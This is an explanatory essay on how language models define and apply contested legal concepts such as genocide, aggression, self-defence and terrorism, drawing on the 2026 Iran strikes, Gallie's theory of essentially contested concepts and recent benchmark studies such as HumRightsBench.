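# How language models define contested legal and political concepts

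## What makes a legal or political term contested?

A contested concept is one whose proper meaning is in dispute, usually because applying the word passes judgment on somebody. Examples include genocide, aggression, terrorism, self-defence and democracy. Most of these words have a legal definition, set out in a treaty, statute or judgment, and a case must meet every element of it. They also have an ordinary meaning, the one competent everyday speakers give them, and courts often start from it when they interpret a text. Scholars add their own definitions, and the resulting meanings overlap but differ. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now explain these words to anybody who asks and apply them to ongoing wars. It therefore matters which meaning they use, but this is harder to determine than it looks.

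Both sides claimed self-defence in the war that began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. *The Best Available Self-Defense* (Khachatryan, 2026) counts close to nine hundred strikes in the first twelve hours, which killed the Supreme Leader and many of Iran's senior commanders. That day, Iran's ambassador in Geneva, Ali Bahreini, called the attack a premeditated act of aggression and claimed for Iran the right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter (Permanent Mission of Iran, *Letter dated 28 February 2026 from the Permanent Mission*, 2026). Ten days later, the American ambassador to the UN, Michael Waltz, wrote to the Security Council that the strikes were self-defence on behalf of the United States and Israel under the same article (United States, *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative*, 2026).

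They cannot both have been right about the opening day because, as Khachatryan points out, nobody has a right of self-defence against an act of self-defence.

Some of this dispute is about facts. One question is whether Iran directed the militias that attacked American forces in Iraq and Syria more than a hundred times between 2021 and 2024, or only armed them. Another is whether diplomacy had failed. Waltz wrote that the United States had exhausted peaceful measures, while Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026) cites Omani mediators who expected technical talks the following week. The two sides also disagree about whether the earlier war of June 2025 had ended. In the U.S. State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), Legal Adviser Reed Rubinstein argued that no party had declared an end to hostilities, but Just Security's *On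 the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* (2026) quotes President Trump announcing their end in June 2025. Documents and witnesses could in principle settle most of these points.

Even if everyone agreed on who fired what, when, and on whose orders, the lawyers would still disagree. Article 51 allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many states accept that this also covers an imminent attack. Waltz wrote that any judgment of imminence had to take in decades of Iranian conduct, beginning with the seizure of the American embassy in 1979. More evidence about missiles would not settle whether "imminent" can cover 47 years of conduct. Six weeks later Rubinstein said that the United States did not rely on imminence at all. On his account the strikes belonged to an armed conflict already under way, so the resort to force needed no new justification.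 The reply in Just Security was that he had replaced "armed attack", which determines when a state may go to war in the first place, with "armed conflict", which determines when the Geneva Conventions apply and can begin with the capture of a single soldier.

Specialist opinion leans heavily, though not unanimously, toward the view that the strikes were illegal. Georgetown Law's *Over 100 International Law Experts Warn* (2026) reports that more than a hundred experts signed a letter saying the strikes violated the UN Charter, and Stanford FSI's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026) calls the attack a war of aggression. A contributor to Just Security's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) instead sees the strikes as the continuation of an existing conflict, and thinks many international lawyers read "imminence" and "armed attack" too narrowly given how states behave. But he concedes that Washington's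 shifting reasons make the case hard to defend on necessity and proportionality.

The two sorts of disagreement affect each other, because the meaning a lawyer picks determines which facts matter. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, has held that arming a militia does not amount to an armed attack by the state that supplies it. On that reading, proof that Iran shipped rockets to a militia changes little. The contributor who defends the wider reading treats massive support as "substantial involvement" in the militia's attacks, which makes the shipping records some of the most important evidence. The argument was still going on in November 2026. EconoTimes' *Iran's Araghchi Challenges U.S. Legal Case for Feb. 28 Strikes* (2026) reports that Iran's foreign minister insists future risks alone do not justify self-defence.

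### Gallie's theory

*Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) gives the standard philosophical account of such disputes. It begins with two remarks about a picture. If two people disagree over whether it is painted in oils or tempera, they agree on what the words mean and can check. If they disagree over whether it is a work of art, they probably disagree about what deserves the name, and checking the canvas will not help. Gallie claims that some disputes of the second kind are respectable even though no argument resolves them, because the parties have real arguments and evidence.

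He explains how with an invented sport that resembles skittles but has no scores or referees. A team becomes "the champions" when people judge that it plays the game best, and each team has its own style, such as bowling for speed, direction or swerve. Each team's supporters call it the true champions and try to win over the others. Nobody is misusing the word, and there is no neutral rule for deciding who is right.

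From this Gallie draws seven conditions for an essentially contested concept:

1. It is "appraisive": it credits somebody with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts, though people value it as a whole.
3. People can describe it in rival ways, by ranking the parts differently.
4. It is open. Circumstances will change what counts, and nobody can lay down in advance how.
5. Each party knows that others contest its use and has some grasp of their criteria.
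6. The rival uses all descend from an original model, or exemplar, whose authority every party accepts.
7. Competition between them plausibly keeps the exemplar's achievement alive or improves on it.

Gallie includes the last two conditions to answer a sceptic, who might say that fans of speed and fans of swerve mean different things by "champions" and argue only because they are confused. He replies that the fans are arguing about the same thing if they all learned the game from the same earlier team and are all trying to continue what it did.

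Democracy is Gallie's political example. Some people take it to mean chiefly that citizens can choose and remove their governments. Others put equal access to office first, or the continuous participation of citizens in public life. All of them look back to the same long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality. Gallie was less sure that democracy met his seventh condition, because he suspected that competition over the word might do more to inflame conflicts between nations than to improve any government.

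Lawyers have since stretched his phrase to cover anything hotly disputed. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron complained about this, pointing out that "essential" means people disagree about the core of the concept as well as its edges.

Gallie's theory is hard to apply to war crimes because his first condition requires a valued achievement, and people condemn war crimes. All of his real examples (art, democracy, social justice and the Christian life) are terms of praise. The political theorist Michael Freeden answered that essentially contested concepts can equally refer to things people condemn. The political scientist John Gerring made the related point that slavery, fascism, terrorism and genocide are hard to define without any pejorative attribute.

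Much of the theory still holds if "grave wrong" replaces "valued achievement". Genocide fits well because it has several parts (the killing, the intent, the kind of group) that people rank differently. Some give most weight to the number of dead and others to the purpose of the killing. It also has an exemplar, because nearly everyone who uses the word accepts the Holocaust as the central case. Terrorism fits less well because a government fighting an insurgency and a movement fighting an occupation may not share a central case. Without one, the sceptic has more reason to suspect that they are using one word for two things.

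Applying Gallie's theory to terms of blame changes the incentives. The supporters in his example want a term of praise for their own team, whereas each party to a dispute wants a term of blame applied to its opponent. It therefore gains from a definition wide enough to cover the other side's conduct and narrow enough to exclude its own. Self-defence works like a term of praise because each side wants it for its own conduct, which is why two enemies could both claim it within a fortnight.

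Cappelen (2023), in *The Concept of Democracy*, disagrees with Gallie and argues that "democracy" is so defective that people should stop using it in most important contexts. He criticizes the word and the concept it expresses, but takes no position on how countries should govern themselves. He holds that a question such as "Is democracy a good form of governance?" has no answer, and that better vocabulary is easily available. For example, people could ask who may vote, on what, and how often. His disagreement with Gallie depends on whether people who use the word in rival ways share enough to be disagreeing about the same thing. Even if he is right about "democracy", his remedy is mostly unavailable for legal terms. A lawyer cannot replace "armed attack" with a clearer term while the UN Charter still contains it.

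### Ambiguity, vagueness and arguing over the word

A word is ambiguous when it has several meanings, as "bank" does. "Aggression" is more troublesome because its meanings are close together. It can mean an act by a state, a crime by a leader, or hostile behaviour in general. A word is vague when its meaning has unclear borders. The definition of genocide is vague where it refers to destroying a group "in part", because it doesn't specify how large a part is enough. Gallie connects ambiguity and vagueness to his theory of essentially contested concepts in a footnote. Such a concept is liable to ambiguity because people have different descriptions of the achievement in mind, and it stays vague because a proper use today doesn't reliably show what the next proper use will be.

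Ordinary ambiguity is easy to resolve by asking which sense the speaker intends. A model that silently picks one of several legitimate senses removes the chance to ask, a failure known as ambiguity collapse. A legislature can resolve vagueness by drawing a line, though its placement will be somewhat arbitrary. Neither remedy works well for a contested concept, because the parties care who ends up on which side of the line and will fight over where it goes.

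Disputes over what a term should mean often look like disputes about the thing it describes. The philosopher Peter Ludlow heard callers to a sports radio show argue over whether Secretariat, a racehorse, belonged on a list of great athletes. Everyone knew how fast the horse had run. The callers were arguing about whether the word "athlete" should include horses, though they talked only about Secretariat. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell call this "metalinguistic negotiation", a dispute in which people argue over how a word should be used by using it.

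In a footnote to his defence of the Iran strikes, Rubinstein wrote that the right of self-defence "cannot rationally be construed" to require a state to wait until a hostile power has a nuclear missile ready to launch, because such a rule would weaken deterrence and reward aggression. These are reasons for giving "self-defence" a certain meaning. If the word worked like "tempera", they would be odd reasons for thinking that it already has that meaning.

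In law, the line between finding a term's meaning and choosing one can be unclear. Under the usual rules of treaty interpretation, lawyers read words in light of the treaty's purpose, so an argument about consequences can be a legitimate argument about what the text means. States also shift meanings by acting on a new reading and seeing who objects. Stahn (2025), in *Save in the Common Interest*, traces one such shift. In 2014 the United States told the Security Council that it could strike the Islamic State group inside Syria without Syria's consent because Syria was "unwilling or unable" to stop the group's attacks. Those words do not appear in Article 51 of the UN Charter. Supporters of the argument included Britain, Germany, Canada and Australia, while Brazil, Mexico and Sri Lanka were among the states that rejected it. Stahn still describes the doctrine as controversial. Khachatryan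 warns that although international law survives when states break it, it may not survive when the states that invoke a rule also redefine it.

Unlike the sport in Gallie's example, which has no officials, law has judges and procedures. A court can end an argument for the parties to a case that would otherwise continue indefinitely, so a model's answer about a legal term can be wrong in a way that an answer about "art" usually cannot. The legal tests for the four terms of violence differ a good deal in how much disagreement they settle.

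### Genocide

Raphael Lemkin introduced the word "genocide" in a book published in late 1944 (Schabas, *Convention for the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide*). The United Nations General Assembly adopted the *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* in 1948. The test in Article II has three elements.

- An act. There are five: killing members of a group; causing them serious bodily or mental harm; deliberately inflicting conditions of life calculated to destroy the group physically; imposing measures intended to prevent births within it; and forcibly transferring its children to another group.
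- A protected group, which must be national, ethnical, racial or religious.
- An intent to destroy that group, in whole or in part, "as such". The perpetrator must aim at the group, and not only at the individuals who happen to be in it.

Whether an act is genocide depends largely on whether it was intended to destroy a group. If an army kills enormous numbers of civilians without that intent, the killings may be war crimes or crimes against humanity, but they are not genocide. A state with that intent can commit genocide without killing anyone, by taking a group's children away and raising them as members of another group, which is not what most people picture when they hear the word.

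Everyday and scholarly uses of "genocide" depart most clearly from the law over political groups. A 1946 General Assembly resolution mentioned these groups, but the states that negotiated the Genocide Convention left them out. The Khmer Rouge killed well over a million people in Cambodia in the 1970s, and "Cambodian genocide" is now the standard phrase, though most of the dead were Khmers whom the regime killed as political or class enemies. In 2018 a UN-backed court convicted two of the regime's leaders of genocide, but the convictions concerned the Vietnamese and Cham minorities. Some scholars define genocide to include political victims. Barbara Harff and Ted Gurr kept the legal boundary and coined "politicide" for the mass killing of political groups.

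### Aggression

Two texts matter here. The UN General Assembly's *Definition of Aggression* (1974), which lawyers usually call Resolution 3314, concerns states. Article 1 defines aggression as armed force that one state uses against another's sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the Charter. Article 2 makes the first use of force in breach of the Charter *prima facie* evidence, meaning evidence that stands until something rebuts it. The Security Council may still decide that there was no aggression, for instance because the consequences were not grave enough. Article 3 lists acts that qualify, subject to Article 2:

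- invasion, attack, military occupation or annexation by force;
- bombardment;
- blockade of ports or coasts;
- an attack on another state's armed forces or its marine and air fleets;
- use of troops stationed abroad by agreement, in breach of that agreement;
- lending territory to another state for an act of aggression;
- sending armed bands to carry out comparably grave attacks, or substantial involvement in such attacks.

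The resolution's list of acts of aggression is not exhaustive, and no political, economic or military consideration can justify aggression. But the resolution does not narrow the cases in which the UN Charter makes force lawful, so a state truly acting in self-defence is not an aggressor. The meaning of "aggression" therefore depends on the meaning of "self-defence", which is also contested.

Negotiators reached the United Nations' *Definition of Aggression* through hard compromise. A UN note on the definition describes how they narrowed the clause on armed groups to "sending" them, after earlier proposals that also covered organising and supporting them. Governments then attached their own interpretations when they adopted the text. The Security Council, which is officially responsible for applying the definition, has rarely if ever used it for its intended purpose, though the International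 Court of Justice has referred to it.

The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, applies to individuals. Article 8 *bis* takes its description of an act of aggression from Resolution 3314 and adds two elements. The accused must be in a position to control or direct the state's political or military action and must plan, prepare, start or carry out the act, and the act must be a "manifest" violation of the UN Charter by its character, gravity and scale. A state can therefore commit aggression without anyone being guilty of the crime of aggression. Someone who says an operation "was aggression" could mean the state's act or the individual crime.

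In everyday speech, the word "aggression" also covers attacks by armed groups, and many people would apply it to the Hamas attack on Israel of 7 October 2023. But both legal texts require force by a state, and Kreß (2026) explains in *At the Outer Limits of the Right of Self-Defence and Beyond* that the international prohibition on the use of force did not bind Hamas, a non-state organisation. Kreß adds that the attackers still broke the law of armed conflict, and that their acts may amount to genocide as well as to war crimes and crimes against humanity. An answer that doesn't call the attack "aggression" can be legally correct and still sound like an excuse to an ordinary reader.

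### Self-defence

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves an "inherent right" of self-defence as an exception to Article 2(4), which forbids states to threaten or use force against each other. Under the article's text, the right applies if an armed attack occurs against a UN member, and the victim may act alone or with other states. They must report their measures to the Security Council immediately, and the right lasts until the Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace. Customary law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding, also requires the force to be necessary and proportionate.

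The classic statement of necessity predates the UN Charter. In 1837 British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamer supplying rebels in Canada. In later correspondence, the American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, demanded that Britain show a necessity of self-defence that was instant and overwhelming, leaving no choice of means and no moment for deliberation. He also required that the force used be neither unreasonable nor excessive. States that accept anticipatory self-defence, against an attack that is about to happen, usually rely on this formula. It offers little support for preventive self-defence, against a danger that may develop later. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear facility in 1981, the United States joined a unanimous Security Council in condemning the attack, and took the view that a state's capacity to injure another is not a sufficient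 basis for force.

Ordinary usage is much looser on this point. Someone who disarms a neighbour known to be building a bomb will probably call it self-defence, and so will most listeners. Khachatryan calls this older idea self-help, and describes it and the Charter's idea of self-defence as "two concepts" with "one name". He thinks both sides in the Iran war have been reasoning with the older idea while keeping the Charter's vocabulary.

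Some of the difficulty comes from the law itself rather than from loose usage. Kreß finds the law uncertain on whether a state attacked by a non-state group may use force in self-defence on the territory of the state from which the group attacked, if that state could not prevent the attack. An answer about such a case should include that uncertainty, because a confident yes or no would be less accurate.

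### Terrorism

States have never agreed on a universal legal definition of terrorism. They have treaties against particular acts, such as hijacking aircraft and taking hostages, but negotiations on a comprehensive convention have been stalled for more than two decades, largely over whether the term should cover people fighting foreign occupation and how to treat the conduct of states' own armed forces. The same disagreement shaped the 1974 Definition of Aggression, in which Article 7 protects the right of peoples under colonial and racist regimes to struggle for self-determination.

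National laws fill the gap with differing definitions of terrorism. In the United States, 22 U.S.C. § 2656f, which governs the State Department's annual terrorism report to Congress, defines it as premeditated, politically motivated violence against noncombatant targets by subnational groups or clandestine agents. 18 U.S.C. § 2331 does not restrict who the perpetrator can be. It covers acts dangerous to human life that violate criminal law and appear intended to intimidate civilians or coerce a government. Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 also covers serious damage to property. A model asked for "the legal definition of terrorism" has to choose a country, and sometimes a statute, before it can answer correctly.

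Ordinary usage of "terrorism" differs from § 2656f in how it treats violence by states. The statute's definition covers only subnational groups and clandestine agents, so it excludes an air force that openly bombs a market to frighten a population, whatever other crimes its commanders commit. Many people would call that bombing state terrorism. Their usage has a historical precedent, since English speakers first used "terrorism" in the 1790s for the rule of the French revolutionary government.

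### Where a model's answer comes from

A language model's answers about "genocide" have four main sources, rather than a single entry that someone could look up. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text that includes the Convention, court judgments and law textbooks, as well as newspapers, speeches and arguments on social media. The second is post-training, in which developers shape how the model answers, for example by rewarding replies that human raters or other models prefer. This affects tone and caution, and may affect which uses of a word the model produces most readily. The third is instructions, which include the user's own wording and usually some text from the company running the service that the user never sees. The fourth is retrieved text, such as web pages that the system finds and gives the model as it answers. For an event later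 than the training data, like the Iran war for a model trained in 2025, retrieved text may supply nearly all the facts, so an answer built on Waltz's letter could differ from one built on Bahreini's.

A model's stated definition is the definition it gives when someone asks what a word means. Its applied concept is the meaning shown by the cases to which it does and does not apply the word. The two can differ because they draw on different writing. Many authors have quoted or paraphrased Article II of the Genocide Convention, so a request for the definition of genocide leads a model towards that wording. A question about a particular massacre leads it towards what people have written about that massacre or similar ones, and most of those people were not working through the definition's three elements. Ordinary training does not force the second answer to follow from the first. A model could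 list the four protected groups correctly and still call a purge of political opponents genocide, even though political groups are not among the four.

People do this too. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and instructing them to go through the elements one by one may narrow the gap. But that instruction cannot settle how much destruction "in part" requires or which reading of "armed attack" to adopt.

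A model's stance is the side it takes on a question, which is distinct from how it defines the words in the question. Two models with the same stance can have different concepts. Both might condemn the strikes of February 2026, while only one calls them aggression because the other reserves the word for manifest violations and does not classify the strikes as one. Two other models might apply the same test for self-defence and reach opposite verdicts because only one accepts that Iran directed the militias. A single answer to "Was this aggression?" therefore mixes the model's concept with its stance and its beliefs about the facts. To separate them, a researcher has to hold the facts fixed and vary one thing at a time. One method is to use a minimal pair, which is two prompts that are identical except for a detail such as which country attacks. If the label changes when only the names do,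 the model is not applying the legal definition consistently, even if it can recite it accurately.

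## Do models know the legal definitions, and can they apply them?

Nobody seems to have published a study that checks language models' own definitions of genocide, aggression or terrorism against the legal definitions. The closest evidence comes from other subjects, including rhyme schemes, phrases in American statutes and the human right to water. It suggests that models recall legal rules fairly well and apply them less reliably, though the scores on the application tests are weaker evidence than they appear.

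### Marking a definition

Suppose someone asks a model for the legal definition of genocide, and it answers: "Genocide is when a government kills large numbers of people because of their ethnicity, religion or political beliefs." Every part of that answer is wrong in some way under the United Nations Genocide Convention, though many readers would accept it.

| Element | Genocide Convention | Loose definition |
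|---|---|---|
| Acts | Killing and four others | Killing only, and in "large numbers", which the Convention does not require |
| Protected groups | National, ethnical, racial, religious | Ethnic and religious only, plus political groups, which the Convention leaves out |
| Intent | To destroy the group, in whole or in part, as such | Missing |
| Perpetrators | Rulers, officials or private individuals | Governments only |

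The missing intent is the worst fault and the easiest to overlook, since the phrase "because of their ethnicity" sounds like an intent but only describes how the killers choose their victims. A gang that murders shopkeepers of one ethnicity to take over their trade chooses them because of their ethnicity, but it may not care whether the rest of the group lives.

To score a definition, a marker could split Article II into twelve items: the five acts, the four groups, and three parts of the intent ("to destroy", "in whole or in part", "as such"). The loose definition contains three of the twelve (killing, ethnic, religious) and adds three things that don't belong.

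*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of moderation and censorship, uses a codebook of written definitions for labelling cases. Its entry for genocide covers acts meant to destroy, wholly or partly, "a national, ethnical or religious group". This includes five of the twelve items, leaving out racial groups, "as such" and all five specific acts. The definition scores only slightly better than the loose one, but it would work far better in practice because it keeps the intent, and most hard cases depend on intent.

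A percentage for "definitional accuracy" means little unless it is reported with the checklist and weights used to calculate it. A sensible grader would report omissions and additions separately, and would fail any definition of genocide that left out intent, however good the rest was. The wording of the question also matters, because someone who asks "What does genocide mean?" may want the ordinary meaning, and a model that gives it has made no legal error.

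Some studies test whether models can label terrorism cases using a definition that the researchers fixed in advance. The codebook in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) uses the American definition in § 2656f and adds rules for difficult cases. An attack aimed mainly at a police checkpoint does not count as terrorism, even if it harms civilians, and the killing of one prominent person counts as assassination instead. *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (2025) uses the broader criteria of the Global Terrorism Database, which cover violence against people or property by non-state actors who pursue a political, economic, religious or social goal through fear or coercion. The checkpoint attack could qualify under these criteria. A good score in such studies shows that a model can label cases the way a codebook requires, but not which definition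 it would have given by itself. *Poli-Bias* (2026) has models classify acts under the Rome Statute, but its LLM judge (a language model that scores other models' answers) compares pairs of answers for bias and does not mark them against the law.

### One definition by GPT-5 mini

Model-written definitions are easy to find. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote roughly a million of them, including the entry on the *crime of aggression*, with no search tool and with its reasoning set to the minimum. Its definition can be checked against Article 8 *bis* of the Rome Statute and the accompanying notes on the crime's elements. States adopted both at the Review Conference of the Rome Statute, in *The crime of aggression* (2010).

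| Article 8 *bis* and its elements | Article's opening sentence | Article's later list of elements |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, preparation, initiation or execution | "Preparation" missing | Missing |
| By someone able to control or direct the state's political or military action | Missing | Present |
| Of an act of aggression by a state | Any illegal armed force by a state | Present, with examples |
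| That is a "manifest" violation of the UN Charter by its character, gravity and scale | Missing | "Manifestly" present, but no character, gravity or scale |
| Awareness of the facts that make it a manifest violation | Missing | Wrong: asks for knowledge of illegality |

The opening sentence ties individual guilt to "acts of armed force by a State in violation of international law". It omits the leadership requirement, so a private who marches over the border with his unit would be guilty. It also omits "manifest", so anyone who ordered a brief and trivial incursion would be guilty too. And because it refers to international law in general instead of the Charter, it seems to cover an unlawful air strike during a lawful war, which would be at most a war crime.

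The later list corrects most of this by saying that only leaders can commit the crime and that the violation must be manifest. But it also adds an error that the opening sentence avoided, by requiring the accused to know that the conduct was illegal. The Review Conference of the Rome Statute ruled this out. The accused must know the relevant facts, but a prosecutor need not prove that he had assessed whether the conduct was legal. The difference could matter a great deal at trial, because leaders who go to war generally have a lawyer's memo declaring the war lawful, and under GPT-5 mini's definition a leader who believed the memo would have a defence.

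This is one article by one small model on one attempt, so it doesn't show how GPT-5 mini generally defines crimes, let alone how larger models define them when they can search and reason at length.

An ordinary fact-check can miss a flaw in a definition. Saeed and Razniewski broke each article they checked into at most ten separate claims and had a small model compare each claim with Wikipedia. For GPT-5 mini, on subjects that Wikipedia covers, the evidence supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2%, and was insufficient to judge the remaining 30.5%. This method checks only the claims an article makes, so a definition that leaves out the leadership requirement can still get a perfect score. A companion paper, *LLMPEDIA* (2026), warns that even a perfect score covers only the sampled claims and that most of the articles have not been audited.

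### What case law added in 2023

GPT-5 mini wrote from memory, but an older experiment gave a model the relevant law. *Explaining Legal Concepts with Augmented Large Language Models (GPT-4)* (Savelka, Ashley and colleagues, 2023) took 42 phrases from United States statutes, such as "navigation equipment" in a law on vessel traffic, and asked GPT-4 how courts had interpreted each one. In one set-up GPT-4 saw only the statute, and in the other it also saw sentences from court decisions that explained the phrase. It wrote a one-sentence and a ten-sentence explanation of each phrase in both set-ups, which made 84 pairs. Two legal scholars on the research team compared the explanations in each pair.

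The explanations GPT-4 wrote from memory looked excellent, and most of their citations were real, down to the volume and page numbers. But the scholars could not find some of the cases, and GPT-4 had invented the content of some real ones. When GPT-4 was given the sentences from court opinions, the scholars found no invented or misdescribed cases. They never judged the explanation from memory to be more factually accurate, though they sometimes found it clearer.

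The remaining faults came from the sentences that GPT-4 received. One was from a dissenting opinion and another from an old case that was later overturned. Some came from state courts, though the phrases were from federal law, and some used the right phrase but discussed a different statute. GPT-4 used all of these sentences in fluent explanations.

The experiment made retrieval look better than it would in practice, because people had already read the court decisions and labelled the most useful sentences by hand. GPT-4 therefore received roughly what an ideal search engine would have found. GPT-4 is also far behind current models, so its rate of invented cases is out of date. The more lasting result is that giving a model sources shifts the main danger from inventing law to relying on the wrong part of real law, which is harder for a layperson to notice.

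### Three cases for testing application

A model that recites Article II perfectly may only have memorised it. Three short cases would test whether it can use the definition.

1. An army besieges a city and shells it for a month, killing 30,000 civilians, nearly all from one ethnic group. The commanders want the city and have no wish to destroy the group. They stop firing on the day it surrenders.
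2. A government takes every young child from a religious minority and gives them to families of the majority, so that the minority will die out. Nobody is hurt physically.
3. A new regime hunts down and kills every member of a banned political party in order to wipe the party out. The members come from every people and faith in the country.

Under the Convention, only the second is genocide. The siege lacks the intent, and a political party is not a protected group. The second case needs careful wording, because international courts generally read "destroy" as physical or biological destruction. If the government only wanted the children to grow up speaking another language, the answer would be less clear.

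The cases are useful because different concepts of genocide give different patterns of answers.

| Case | The Convention | "Genocide is mass killing" | "Genocide is destroying any group on purpose" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siege | No | Yes | No |
| Children | Yes | No | Yes |
| Political party | No | Yes | Yes |

Someone who thinks of genocide as mass killing gets all three cases wrong, so a model's answers can reveal a good deal about the concept it applies, whatever definition it states. A minimal pair makes the test sharper. If the regime in the third case hunts down an ethnic minority instead of a political party, and nothing else changes, the answer should change to yes.

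The marker also has to read the model's reasons. A model that says the siege was not genocide because 30,000 deaths are too few reaches the right conclusion but misstates the law.

### Knowing a definition without being able to use it

The best-known evidence that models can define concepts they cannot use comes from outside law. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. In its opening example, GPT-4o explains an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, fails to write one, and then correctly identifies its own lines as not rhyming.

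Mancoridis and colleagues begin by explaining why exams work on people. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function that labels every possible example as valid or invalid. Nobody can check every example, but people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of predictable ways, so a small set of questions can catch all of the usual misunderstandings. They call such a set a keystone if any person who answers all of it correctly must have the correct interpretation. A model may misunderstand in ways that no person would. It could then answer the whole keystone correctly and still label other examples wrongly, which they call potemkin understanding, after the fake villages.

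The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had the definition right, it then had to judge examples, produce its own and edit given ones. The failure rates were 0.55 for judging, 0.40 for producing and 0.40 for editing.

The researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing, which gets half of all yes-or-no questions wrong, would score 1. The 0.55 therefore means the models were wrong on about 27% of the examples they judged. That is still a lot for concepts they had just defined correctly. The seven models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are several generations old, and the gap could be quite different in current ones.

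The argument makes two assumptions that fit law poorly. The first is that a person who defines a concept correctly must understand it. That is plausible for a haiku, but plenty of law students can recite Article II and still misapply it in an exam. The second is that there is a single correct *f*\*. Lawyers agree on *f*\* for genocide in cases like the siege and the banned party, where the intent is stipulated, but they disagree in many of the cases that reach a court.

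### HumRightsBench

The most direct recent test of legal application is HumRightsBench, a benchmark for human rights law. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot covering one right, the right to water. This right is a good subject for a test because states owe several duties under it. They must respect it (not cut people off), protect it (stop others from cutting people off) and fulfil it (provide water where people have none).

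Each scenario is a short story. In one, residents of a poor settlement in the invented state of Hydronia depend on a few communal taps that are often dry, or pay several days' wages for unsafe water from private boreholes. More specific versions focus on one aspect, such as women and children walking for hours to contaminated sources, or a state budget that favours industrial projects over pipes.

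The questions follow the four steps of legal reasoning taught in law schools (issue, rule, application and conclusion), except that Thais and colleagues replaced the conclusion with proposed remedies. They reasoned that human rights workers rarely deliver verdicts and more often have to recommend what a state should do. The issue step has two types of question and the others have one each, making five in all. In May 2026, they ran each question five times on each of four models: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3 (in its lighter Flash version) and Qwen 3.5-9B, a small open model. The last column below gives the share of ratings in which experts approved the questions for that step.

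| Question | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3 | Qwen 3.5-9B | Expert approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue: which obligation did the state violate? | 0.520 | 0.473 | 0.540 | 0.394 | 0.729 |
| Issue: which kind of failure is most present? | 0.675 | 0.595 | 0.710 | 0.519 | 0.729 |
| Recall: which rule applies? | 0.715 | 0.774 | 0.765 | 0.494 | 0.913 |
| Application: rank the rules | 0.225 | 0.180 | 0.240 | 0.025 | 0.633 |
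| Remedies: what should the state do? | 0.550 | 0.520 | 0.630 | 0.531 | 0.850 |
| Overall | 0.537 | 0.508 | 0.577 | 0.339 | |

Overall scores range from 0.339 to 0.577, and scores on single tasks from 0.025 to 0.774. (Qwen's five task scores actually average 0.393, so its published total may contain a swapped digit or reflect a missing run.) The three leading models choose the right treaty article about three times in four, but identify the violated obligation only about half the time. Thais and colleagues consider this weakness at detecting violations their most worrying result, because a mistake there undermines every later step.

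That may be right, but some of the "mistakes" are probably defensible answers. A government violates its obligation to protect if it leaves people at the mercy of borehole owners, and its obligation to fulfil if it underfunds the public taps. Hydronia's government does both, but the model has to choose the obligation "most clearly violated". The experts complained that some of the stories fitted more than one type of failure, and they did not approve the issue questions in more than a quarter of their ratings.

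The application scores look like a collapse, from about 0.75 for recall to about 0.2. They show much less than that. The task gives the model some five to seven rules to rank by relevance, and marks the ranking with Kendall's τ, which takes every pair of rules and computes

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs.

A ranking passes if τ is at least 0.7. A ranking of five rules, which has ten pairs, passes with one pair reversed (τ = 0.8) but fails with two (τ = 0.6), so a nearly perfect ranking can score zero. Random guessing would pass about 4% of the time with five rules and 1.5% with seven, so Qwen's score of 0.025 is about what guessing would produce. The other three models do far better than chance.

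The answer key is also debatable. It always ranks binding treaties above non-binding guidance, but the question asks for relevance as well as applicability. The main treaty article on living standards does not mention water. A UN committee derived the right to water from it in a non-binding comment, and a lawyer could reasonably call that comment the most relevant text in the list. Thais and colleagues concede that the task goes only slightly beyond recall and does not show that a model can reason about the facts of a case. They are designing better questions, but for now HumRightsBench measures recall fairly well and barely tests application.

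Two other recent projects on the laws of war test how models behave, which doesn't show whether they can state the rules. A forthcoming study by Kennedy and Heath, which Thais and colleagues describe, tests whether models will produce deepfakes of prisoners of war that breach the Geneva Conventions' protections. A model could obey the rule on prisoners without being able to state it, or state it and still break it. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) benchmarks legal risk in models' military decisions.

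### What "accuracy" can mean when experts disagree

Sixteen human rights specialists agreed to check the HumRightsBench material, but so many dropped out that three of the nine scenarios got no ratings. The other six did well on realism, with approval between 0.70 and 1.00. There was much less agreement on remedies. Two people rated forty sets of proposed remedies, and HumRightsBench used their ratings to set the pass mark for an automatic scorer. Their agreement on whether an answer was good enough had a Cohen's kappa of 0.02, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their finer scores correlated somewhat (0.42), so they were not rating at random, but they did not agree on where the pass mark should be. A model's score of 0.52 or 0.63 for remedies depends on that pass mark, so it is uncertain for the same reason.

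Disagreement between experts also limits how high a model can score. Suppose two experts give the same label to a share *p* of the items. A model can match both experts on those items and at most one on the rest, so its average agreement with the pair cannot exceed *p* + (1 − *p*)/2.

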